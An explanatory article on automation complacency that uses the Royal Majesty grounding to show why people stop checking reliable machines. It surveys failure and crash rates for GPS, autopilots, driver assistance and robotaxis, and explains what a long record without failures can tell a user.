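# Is it rational to ignore rare failures of GPS and autopilot?

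## When is trust in a reliable machine called complacent?

Automation complacency is a term from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Roughly, it means checking a machine too little because the machine nearly always works. The machines are decision aids, which inform, warn, recommend or act on a person's behalf while the person keeps some responsibility for the result. Examples include a car's satellite navigator, a ship's autopilot, a cockpit warning light and the system that holds a car in its lane. People who use such machines for a long time come to rely on them, which means they act on the machine's output, or leave the machine to act, without checking it. Many researchers and accident investigators treat this as a hazard. Critics answer that people have limited attention, and that watching a machine that almost never fails may be a poor way to use it.

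### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A standard example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995, a trip of about 41 hours. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

About 52 minutes into the voyage, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose at its connector. GPS, the Global Positioning System, calculates a position from satellite signals, which the receiver could no longer get. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one, the compass heading and the distance run at the measured speed. Dead reckoning of this kind leaves out sideways drift from wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions. Its designers at STN Atlas had expected a device that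 identified itself as a GPS to send only satellite positions. The receiver's designers at Raytheon had expected any autopilot to read the marker that their device attached to invalid data, but this one did not. For more than a day, the wind pushed the ship to the west-southwest while the map on the radar screen showed it on track.

Several things might have revealed the error. When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it gave a one-second chirp like a wristwatch alarm and displayed the small letters SOL and DR, which mean that the satellite solution is missing and that dead reckoning has replaced it. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, and the installer had never connected a louder external alarm. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they used coordinates from the same receiver, so the plot repeated the error. The autopilot had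 a loud alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed from its own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed almost exactly. The crew normally set the depth alarm for 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage it was set to zero, the setting for harbours.

On the second evening, the officers began to get other evidence of the ship's position. The chief officer was expecting the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared about when and where the display had led him to expect it. The glare of the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy, which was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer took over at eight and never found the next buoy, but he told the master he had seen it. He later testified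 that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket Island and not normally visible from the lanes. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers believed they were. None of the 1,509 people on board were injured. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

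### A sound inference or a lapse?

The officers had a decent case for trusting GPS. It had been their normal source of position for the ship's three years or so in service, and they thought it better than anything else on the bridge. The NTSB suggested that they may have taken this record as a reason to drop the traditional practice of using two independent sources. People reason the same way about lifts and light switches every day without anyone objecting.

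The crew knew that the GPS had not "always been right before", and they had a name for its failures: chopping. The signal would drop out for a few minutes, the radar map would jump about, and the autopilot's position alarm would usually sound. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna, and complaints about chopping became much rarer. The officers had therefore learned from experience that GPS failures were rare, short and easy to notice. The failure of 9 June was, for practical purposes, a silent failure, meaning one that sets off no alert, so that only a check can reveal it. (The chirp and the small letters were an alert of a sort, but they were hard to notice from the bridge console.) The officers' experience of chopping was weak evidence about failures of this kind.

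The officers are also harder to excuse because they could have checked the GPS in seconds. The ship carried a second position receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land, and an officer plotting the hourly fix had both receivers to hand. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with an error that had reached 17 miles by 22:25, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers. The second officer said that he regarded Loran-C as a backup for when the GPS failed, but that policy works only if the officer has some way of knowing that the GPS has failed.

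Whether it was reasonable to trust the GPS also depends on the part of the voyage. On the first afternoon, in open ocean, a one-mile position error endangered nobody. By ten the next evening, the ship was close to some of the most dangerous shoals on the coast of the United States, a buoy was missing, and there were lights where there should have been none. The GPS's past record was much the same at both times, but the stakes and the rest of the evidence had changed, so an inference that was fair on the first afternoon had become a bad one.

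In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cites the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automated features of the bridge, the company's failure to train the officers, the design of the equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. The statement does not use the word "complacency", but "overreliance" raises the same difficulty. It means more reliance than was proper, so anyone who uses the word has to decide how much reliance would have been proper.

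### Names for the errors

Researchers distinguish two ways a decision aid can mislead people. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. The position alarm did not sound, for example, so nobody checked the receiver. A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong, as the chief officer did when he identified a buoy from a map that was miles off. Automation bias is the broader tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants, or to let it replace one's own search for evidence. A clear example is the second officer's report of a buoy he had not seen, which he made because the GPS showed the ship next to it.

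The base rate of a failure is how often it occurs in a given class of situations. The class has to be stated because the rate depends on it. For example, the number of GPS dropouts per voyage is very different from the number of undetected GPS dropouts per voyage near land. The long tail is the many kinds of failure that are each very rare but together make up a large share of the risk. One example is a loose cable that exposes a disagreement between two manufacturers about a data format. Few people would have thought to list that failure in advance, and many others are about as likely.

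The positive predictive value of an alarm system is the share of its alarms that signal a real problem. When it is low, people tend to stop responding. Something similar may have happened on the Royal Majesty. The letters SOL and DR had appeared during every episode of chopping and then gone away, and the NTSB thought the officers had perhaps learned to pay them little attention. People also get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, which is called the vigilance decrement. It affects even people who are trying hard, which is one reason to be careful with the word "complacent".

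### What the definitions leave out

The definition of complacency that researchers quote most often comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA programme that collects confidential incident reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It describes complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance and that rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Everyone who does not check a machine assumes that it is in order, so whether they are complacent under this definition depends mainly on whether that assumption is justified.

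An assumption is better judged by the evidence available at the time than by whether it turned out to be true. It is unjustified if that evidence did not support it strongly enough, given what was at stake. If the outcome decided the matter, every undetected failure would prove complacency and the same behaviour on the hundred previous voyages would be fine, even though the officers knew no more on those voyages than on the bad one. However, the definition does not specify how much evidence is enough.

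Earl Wiener, an American psychologist who studied cockpit automation, described complacency in 1981 as a psychological state marked by a "low index of suspicion". The phrase comes from medicine, where a doctor with a high index of suspicion for a disease considers it early and tests for it readily. But a doctor who suspected a very rare disease in every patient would do a lot of harm. Low suspicion is appropriate when a disease is very rare, unless it is serious enough, and the test cheap enough, to make testing worthwhile anyway. So "low" has to mean lower than it should be, and the definition again lacks a standard for how much suspicion is appropriate. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) has the same problem, because it equates complacency with "sub-optimal monitoring", which presupposes that somebody has worked out the optimum.

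A standard for judging complacency might come from written rules, professional custom or a normative model. On the Royal Majesty, a company circular required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but it gave no method and did not require them to compare GPS with Loran-C. An officer could have complied by copying coordinates from the faulty GPS receiver twice an hour. A guide posted on the bridge was more useful because it required officers to call the master if they failed to sight a navigation mark by the expected time. The second officer clearly broke that rule. Following the professional custom of using two independent sources of position would have saved the ship. But rules and customs can demand too much or too little, and some date from when equipment was less reliable. Judging the rule itself requires a normative model, a calculation of what an ideal decision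 maker would do, against which behaviour can be compared.

For these reasons, it is safest to define complacency as checking a machine less than a stated standard requires. Anyone who calls a user complacent must then say which standard the user failed to meet.

### Three questions in one word

Even with a standard in hand, "complacent" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

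Whether trust is complacent depends partly on whether the person's estimate of the failure rate is right. The officers seem to have judged correctly that the GPS rarely failed, but wrongly that it would not fail without an obvious warning. Nobody had taught them otherwise. Their training on the bridge system was all on the job, mostly in routine conditions, and the NTSB found that they lacked knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode.

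Whether trust is complacent also depends on whether the amount of checking suits the estimated failure rate and the stakes. A person who estimates the rate correctly can still check too little, because the possible loss is enormous or the check takes almost no effort, and can also check too much. If the second officer had believed that the GPS failed silently once in ten thousand voyages, a glance at the Loran-C near the shoals might still have been worth the few seconds, but an hour of star sights in mid-ocean probably would not have been worth the time.

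Attention can fail even when a person means to check an instrument, as seems to have happened on the Royal Majesty. Every hour an officer read the coordinates off a display, about three inches by three and a half, that was also showing SOL and DR. The officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them on this voyage. The crew noticed them immediately after the grounding. A belief about failure rates doesn't explain this, and neither does a decision to save effort, because the officers were already looking at the instrument. STN Atlas had cautioned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

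An investigator who blames complacency still needs to find out which problem occurred, because each needs a different remedy. If people misjudge how reliable the machine is, information about how it fails can correct their estimate. If they check too little for the stakes, a rule or an easier check may help. If someone looks at a warning but doesn't take it in, these remedies will do little, and a different display or a louder alarm is more likely to help.

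### Who is supposed to be watching?

All of this applies only if the person has a duty to check, and on the road that duty depends on the kind of system. Driver assistance does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating, while the driver supervises throughout and must be ready to step in at any moment without a warning. Automated driving does the whole driving task within stated limits, such as certain roads, speeds or weather, and needs no supervision within them. SAE International, an engineering body, puts driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of its scale and automated driving at levels 3 to 5. At level 3 a person must still take over when the system signals, while at levels 4 and 5 the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without help.

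A passenger who reads a book in a driverless taxi is not complacent, because passengers aren't responsible for supervising the car. A driver who reads while using a level 2 driver-assistance system has given up the only safeguard against failures that trigger no warning, though the two situations can feel the same for months. Autopilots on ships and aircraft are like level 2 systems, despite their name, because the crew remains responsible for noticing when they fail.

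### The main positions

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and several colleagues have done the most to make complacency measurable in the laboratory. In a review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat complacency as a matter of attention. It appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

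In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator for failing to detect signals. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes this passage in *Complacency*, which asks whether investigators should use the word at all. Moray and Inagaki argued that the charge makes sense only if the operator's monitoring is compared with optimal monitoring, and that even an optimal monitor will sometimes miss a failure because they have to divide their attention among many instruments.

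Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) go further in *Human factors and folk models* and doubt that complacency explains anything. They argue that the concept only replaces one label with another, that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. They would rather study what people observably do than infer a state of mind. Twenty years later, in *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) were still criticising their field for treating people as components of a work system.

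The Royal Majesty case partly supports each side. The officers' failure to notice the letters on the display looks like the failure of attention that Parasuraman studied. But calling the officers complacent adds little to the list of things they did not do, much as Dekker and Hollnagel would predict. Moray and Inagaki's demand is the hardest to meet, because to say how often the officers should have compared the two receivers, one would have to know how often a GPS receiver goes wrong without anyone on the bridge finding out.

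## How often do GPS and autopilots fail?

It is hard to find out how often a receiver fails unnoticed, partly because "the GPS failed" can mean at least four things. The receiver may lose the satellite signals and have no position to give. It may calculate a false position. The position may be right but the map wrong, so the screen shows a road where there is a river. Or both may be right, but the routing software picks a bad road, such as a steep farm track in winter. On the Royal Majesty, the loss of signal led to a false position because the autopilot treated dead reckoning as a satellite fix.

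### What GPS promises

The US government, which operates GPS, publishes a performance standard for the free civilian signal. In the 2020 edition, it commits to a horizontal error of at most 8 metres 95% of the time, averaged over the globe, and at most 15 metres at the worst location. These limits cover errors from the satellites and their control system but not from the receiver's surroundings, so a phone between tall buildings can be much further off even when every satellite meets the standard.

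The 95% figure also doesn't limit how large the other 5% of errors can be. Engineers cover large errors with a separate measure called integrity, which is based on the chance that an error exceeds a stated limit without a prompt alert. The standard allows each satellite up to a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour that its signal goes badly wrong without a timely alert. With about 31 working satellites and 8,760 hours in a year, that allows 31 × 8,760 ÷ 100,000, or about 2.7, such faults a year across the whole system. The aviation limit is stricter. For ordinary en-route flight, the chance of a misleading satellite position without an alert must stay below 1 in 10 million per hour. Aircraft receivers meet this limit by comparing the satellites' signals and rejecting any that are inconsistent with the rest.

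These limits apply only to accidental equipment failures. They don't cover signal interference by people on the ground, which is now the bigger worry in aviation.

### Jamming and spoofing in the air

Satellite signals are weak, so a transmitter can jam them by drowning them out. A transmitter can also spoof them by broadcasting counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. The *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade body, covers both kinds of interference with GNSS (GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts). Crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving a position. Spoofing is harder to detect and sometimes sets off no cockpit warning.

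The best public figures come from an IATA programme in which more than 300 operators share data that their aircraft record automatically. GPS losses per 1,000 flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, and the provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1. The 2025 figure is about one loss for every 18 flights, although some flights may have had several.

This count includes every loss the equipment recorded, whether or not it caused problems for anyone on board. Crews report failures about a hundred times less often than the equipment records them. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) gives both rates for January 2023 to September 2024: 79.85 recorded losses and 0.77 reported interference events per 1,000 flights. Crews probably leave many losses unreported, and many are probably too short to matter. The two counts also cover different sets of flights. The recorded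 rate is less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because it is well above both yearly figures that IATA later published from the same programme for 2023 and 2024. The analysts may have changed their rule for what counts as an event, or used a different set of aircraft.

Faqir gives a rate of 0.21 spoofing reports per 1,000 flights, or one in about 4,800 flights. If a flight lasts two hours, that is roughly one report per 10,000 hours, a thousand times the rate accepted in aviation for unannounced errors. The comparison is loose because crews had noticed the spoofing they reported. The true rate of spoofing must be higher than the reported one, since crews can't report spoofing they don't notice. The automatic records can't yet be used to count these missing cases, because IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing in them.

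Ground-proximity warnings give indirect evidence of spoofing. The warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, so a false position can trigger a "pull up" warning when there is nothing to hit. Faqir counts 1.20 of these warnings per 1,000 flights during cruise, when an airliner is normally far above any mountain. Some may have other causes, but the figure is nearly six times the rate of spoofing reports. Between 2023 and 2025, incident reports rose 67% for jamming and 193% for spoofing, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*.

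Most of these events end safely. In November 2026, interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in Finland. The aircraft climbed away, approached from another direction and landed on time (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*). Airliners have other ways to navigate, and Careen points out in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that losing GPS does not suddenly leave an aircraft unable to navigate safely.

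In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that GPS receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. Crews may also be unsure at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft or in the airspace around them, according to Franklin's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), written for the European regulator EASA. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medical flight crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS.

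### How much the region matters

A worldwide average is a poor guide for a pilot in the Baltic. *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), published by the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, gives figures for the airspace of Warsaw, Vilnius, Riga, Tallinn, Helsinki and Sweden. The share of flights affected by interference there grew from about 7.5% in May 2024 to about 27.4% in April 2025, and passed 42% in some of the six regions. The affected governments compiled these numbers for a complaint against Russia, so they had an interest in the result. But the data come from signals that the aircraft broadcast, and the UN's telecommunications agency also concluded that the source of the interference was on Russian territory. Further south, a transmitter at Rostov spoofed 293 flights between November 2024 and February 2025, and their reported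 positions circled the city.

Local rates also change quickly. Latvian airspace had 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, nearly fifty times as many (LETA, 2026, *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%*). The first ten months of 2026 had 848 cases, 27.7% fewer than in the same period of 2025. Poland's telecommunications institute recorded major disruption along the country's north coast on 63% of days in August 2026 (Parsonson, 2026, *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast*).

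These units can't be converted into one another. A bad day on the Polish coast may affect a few receivers or all of them. The Bulgarian news agency BTA (2025) reported that about 40% of civil flights in Europe operate in areas with jamming, but some of those flights may have kept their signal throughout.

Pilots can also encounter GPS interference outside the Baltic and the Middle East. IATA lists hotspots in Brazil, Argentina, India, Myanmar and South Africa. Some sources may move. Katola reports that one analyst attributed the jamming over Stockholm in November 2026 to a ship with its own tracker switched off, although a Danish naval officer pointed to Russia. In the United States, the congressional watchdog GAO reported in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. EASA and EUROCONTROL assume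 in their *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) that interference will persist for the foreseeable future.

### Ships, maps and routes

Shipping seems to have no public counterpart to the airlines' recorded data. Ships broadcast their positions, and analysts look for tracks that jump inland or run in circles. But a ship that appears in the wrong place may have a spoofed receiver, or its crew may be broadcasting a false position to hide where it has been. A count of suspicious tracks therefore overstates GPS failure by an unknown amount, and it misses any receiver that is wrong by only a mile or two. Mariners also lost a backup when the United States shut down its Loran-C stations in 2010. Officers on the same voyage today could not check GPS against Loran-C, which would have saved the Royal Majesty in 1995.

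Map errors and bad routes are probably the failures that drivers meet most often, but they are also the least well measured. The big navigation companies do not publish the share of their routes that include a closed road or an impossible turn, and there is no obvious choice between counting errors per trip, per mile or per junction. Most of these errors delay a driver by a few minutes. The device gives no warning of them, because the receiver is working and the position is correct. But a driver can usually see a barrier or a flooded road, whereas a pilot in cloud cannot check a spoofed position by looking outside.

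### Aircraft autopilots

An autopilot can malfunction by disconnecting or steering wrongly. A flight can also go wrong while the autopilot works as designed, because the crew entered the wrong instructions or misread its mode, or because the autopilot is following a false GPS position. EASA and EUROCONTROL list climbs not coordinated with air traffic control and deviations from the route among the side effects of GPS interference. A count of broken autopilots would include only the malfunctions.

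Regulators set design targets for the first kind. A manufacturer has to show that a failure capable of destroying an airliner is extremely improbable, in practice about one in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer calculates this before the aircraft enters service, and for less serious failures it assumes that the crew responds correctly.

For ordinary service, the closest thing to a measurement comes from line operations safety audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on normal flights and records what goes wrong and how the crew handles it. A working group of regulators, airlines and manufacturers used these audits in a 2013 report to the FAA, and found that crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Most such malfunctions are minor, and many have nothing to do with the autopilot, but the figure leaves out every time a pilot corrected an autopilot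 that was working as designed. There seems to be no public figure for how often crews step in.

Accidents, by contrast, are well counted. Careen gives a rate of 1.32 per million flights in 2025 from all causes, with eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights. At the audits' rate, about 200,000 in a million flights would have a malfunction, or roughly 150,000 for every accident. The two rates come from different years and different sets of flights, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Crews and backup systems prevent nearly all malfunctions from causing accidents, so the accident rate can be low even when equipment needs attention quite often.

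### What a crash rate with a driver measures

The same problem is worse in cars, because the driver may be the only backup. Suppose a level 2 system makes *m* dangerous errors per million miles, and the driver fails to catch a fraction *u* of them. Leaving aside crashes that other people cause, there are *m* × *u* crashes per million miles. That rate is one if the system makes one dangerous error and the driver misses it, or if the system makes a thousand and the driver catches 999. Without a driver, the first system would still crash about once per million miles, but the second would crash about a thousand times.

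A person deciding whether to watch the road needs to know *m*, but nearly all the published figures are for *m* × *u*. Interventions per mile are closer to *m*, but carmakers rarely publish them, and a nervous driver will take over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. In 2020, the American Automobile Association drove cars with driver assistance for about 4,000 miles and logged a problem roughly every 8 miles, mostly in keeping to the lane. Today's systems are better, and many of those problems would have been harmless, but that rate is about 125,000 problems per million miles, and drivers in general have only a few crashes over that distance.

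Regulators' incident reports don't record how much a system was used, so they can't show how often it fails. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain serious crashes if driver assistance was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash can count even if the driver had already taken over. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found 236 such Tesla crashes in July 2026, a record, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found more deaths in later filings and noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from them. Without mileage data, a record month may mean that the system got worse or that more people used it. Companies whose cars transmit crash data automatically will also find and report more crashes than companies that wait for customers to complain.

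### Why the average driver is a poor yardstick

Tesla says its Full Self-Driving system (FSD), which needs a supervising driver despite its name, is ten times safer than human drivers. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that US senators have asked for proof. They are right to ask, because this kind of comparison can make a system look safer even if it adds no safety.

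A system can appear safer than human drivers because it is used on easier roads. Suppose that people crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles in cities, and drive equally on both. They average 2.5 crashes per million miles. A system exactly as safe as they are on each kind of road, but used on highways for 80% of its miles, would average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. Its maker could advertise 36% fewer crashes. Drivers may also switch assistance off when the weather turns bad or a junction looks difficult, so that the hardest miles are counted as human driving.

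The age of the car matters too. The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, and many lack automatic emergency braking. A new car would crash less often than the average car even with its driver assistance switched off. Reporting rules can skew the result further if a company counts its own crashes only when airbags deploy, but counts every human crash known to the police. A fair test would compare the same model on the same kinds of road with the system on and off, and count crashes the same way.

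Critics of Tesla face the same difficulties. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous newsletter Motorhead (2026) counted Tesla driver-assistance crashes from January to September 2026 in which airbags deployed. There were 414 away from highways, up 186% on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Over roughly the same time, the city share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42%. With the invented crash rates above, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 9%, so it cannot explain much of the increase. Growth in total miles could explain a lot of it. Motorhead argues, plausibly, that crashes grew faster than miles, but these figures don't settle it because the crash counts seem to cover all of Tesla's driver assistance while the mileage is for FSD alone.

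### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis give a cleaner measurement because no driver is there to catch the errors. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo driving. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

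Waymo's own figures are larger and more favorable. The company says that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports this figure with some caution about the method, and *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) puts the same reduction at 82%. If 841 is 82% of the expected total, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and Waymo had about 185, or roughly 0.7 per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.8. For serious crashes, the company claims a 95% reduction, according to *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026).

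The human benchmarks are not very consistent. Waymo's implied 3.8 is for crashes with injuries, yet it is almost as high as the Institute's 4.06 for crashes in general. The two comparisons must differ in the streets they cover, what they count as a crash, or how they adjust for unreported crashes. Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that driverless cars' crash data are much harder to sort through than human drivers' data. Averages across cities also hide differences. Carscoops singles out Austin as the exception in *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

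Even so, Waymo and an outside body both find that its cars have a large advantage, and the benchmark could be off by a fair amount without eliminating a gap of two thirds. It is reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do on the streets where they operate, though how much less is uncertain.

Raw crash counts can make driverless cars seem more dangerous even as their crash rate falls. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Humans also sometimes intervene in "driverless" cars. In the latest crash reports on Tesla's robotaxis, Motorhead found that remote operators had intervened five times.

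### The rates side by side

The rows below do not share a denominator, so the rates cannot rank the machines against one another.

| Failure | Rate | Denominator | Usual consequence | Does it announce itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite signal goes badly wrong without a timely alert | At most 1 in 100,000 (a promised limit) | Per satellite, per hour | Receiver rejects the satellite, or position is wrong | Only if the receiver compares satellites |
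| Airliner loses GPS signal | 57.1 (2025, provisional) | Per 1,000 flights | Crew uses other navigation; more work | Usually |
| Interference in the Baltic region | 27.4% (April 2025) | Flights in six airspace regions | Lost or degraded position; occasionally a broken-off approach | Jamming usually; spoofing often not |
| Spoofing that crews report | 0.21 (January 2023 to September 2024) | Per 1,000 flights | False position, false terrain warnings | Often not |
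| Map error or bad route | No public rate | Trips, miles or junctions | Delay or a wrong road | No, but often visible to the driver |
| Aircraft malfunction of any kind | About 20% (2013 report) | Normal flights with an observer | Crew deals with it | Often |
| Autopilot follows a wrong instruction or position | No public rate | Flights or flight hours | Crew corrects the path | Often not |
| Driver assistance makes an error | About 1 (2020 road test) | Per 8 miles | Driver corrects the steering or speed | Often not |
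| Serious crash with Tesla driver assistance | 236 (July 2026) | None; a monthly count | Airbag deployment or injury; four crashes were fatal | Often not in time |
| Waymo crash, all kinds | 1.28 | Per million driverless miles | Mostly minor damage | Passenger has no duty to watch |
| Waymo crash with injury | About 0.7 (worked out from company figures) | Per million driverless miles | Injury | Passenger has no duty to watch |

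## What can years without a failure tell a user?

Several of these failures have no published rate, so users mostly rely on their own experience, which is usually a long run of trips without a failure. Such a run puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, and that limit is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails on each trip with probability *p*, and the outcome of one trip has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* trips in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck, so large values of *p* are hard to believe. By convention, statisticians reject the values that would produce a run this clean less than 5% of the time. The largest value they keep is the one for which

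(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Thus, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

A driver who makes two trips a day reaches 3,000 trips in about four years. If the navigator never fails in that time, the driver can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, but not much lower ones. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, 74% of drivers would have a clean record after 3,000 trips. The share would be 97% at 1 in 100,000 and 99.7% at one in a million, so a clean record is almost no help in deciding between those two rates. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, the driver would need 300,000 clean trips, or about 400 years of driving.

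The officers of the Royal Majesty had even less evidence. If the ship made one cruise a week, it completed about 150 cruises in its three years of service, and a perfect record over 150 cruises is compatible with a failure on 1 cruise in 50.

Also, users can count only the failures they notice. Suppose a driver would notice one navigator failure in ten. The 3,000 clean trips then limit noticed failures to 1 in 1,000 trips, but all failures together could be as common as 1 in 100. Someone who never checks will learn of a silent failure only if it causes visible trouble. So the more a person relies on a machine without checking it, the weaker their clean record is as evidence that relying on it is safe.

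### From a limit to an estimate

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well. A person deciding how often to check needs a best estimate, which is usually lower. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived one by assuming that, before any trials, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *n* trials with *s* failures, the chance of a failure on the next trial is then (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), known as the rule of succession. For 3,000 trips without a failure, it gives 1 in 3,002.

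Laplace used his formula to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident than the formula allows. Drivers also know something about navigators before they use one. No buyer believes that a new navigator has a 50% chance of failing on more than half of its trips, as Laplace's assumption implies.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the starting assumption matters a great deal when there are no failures to count. Another standard assumption, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, would halve the driver's estimate to about 1 in 6,000. Winkler and his colleagues recommend starting from knowledge of similar cases instead. In one of their examples, a new contrast agent for medical imaging caused no serious reactions in 167 patients.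 The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor who starts from that figure, with some allowance for uncertainty, gets a best estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the failure rate can be a mistake. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-alarm rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues thought 1 in 14,000 was a better estimate of that rate, which raises the chance to 5.3%. The upper bound therefore made the disorder seem about a third as likely. Similarly, a driver who took 1 in 1,000 as the navigator's real failure rate would be too quick to overrule it.

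When failures are very rare, a user's own record adds little. Suppose a driver believes from published tests that a navigator fails once in 100,000 trips, and gives that belief as much weight as 100,000 trips of experience. After 3,000 trips without a failure, the driver's estimate moves only to 1 in 103,000, and nearly all of the driver's confidence still comes from evidence other people collected.

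### What a fleet adds

Pooling the records of many users solves much of this problem. Suppose 100,000 drivers each make 3,000 trips with a navigator that fails once in 100,000 trips. About 97,000 of them never have a failure, but all the drivers together make 300 million trips and have about 3,000 failures, which is enough to estimate the rate to within a few percent. Somebody has to collect those failures, however, and aircraft record more GPS losses than crews report, which suggests that many would be missed.

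*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the arithmetic of the rule of three for self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million, the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, so the fleet's distance equals more than 450 driving lifetimes.

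A real fleet will have some deaths, which increases the distance needed to assess its safety. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it takes about 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human injury rate.

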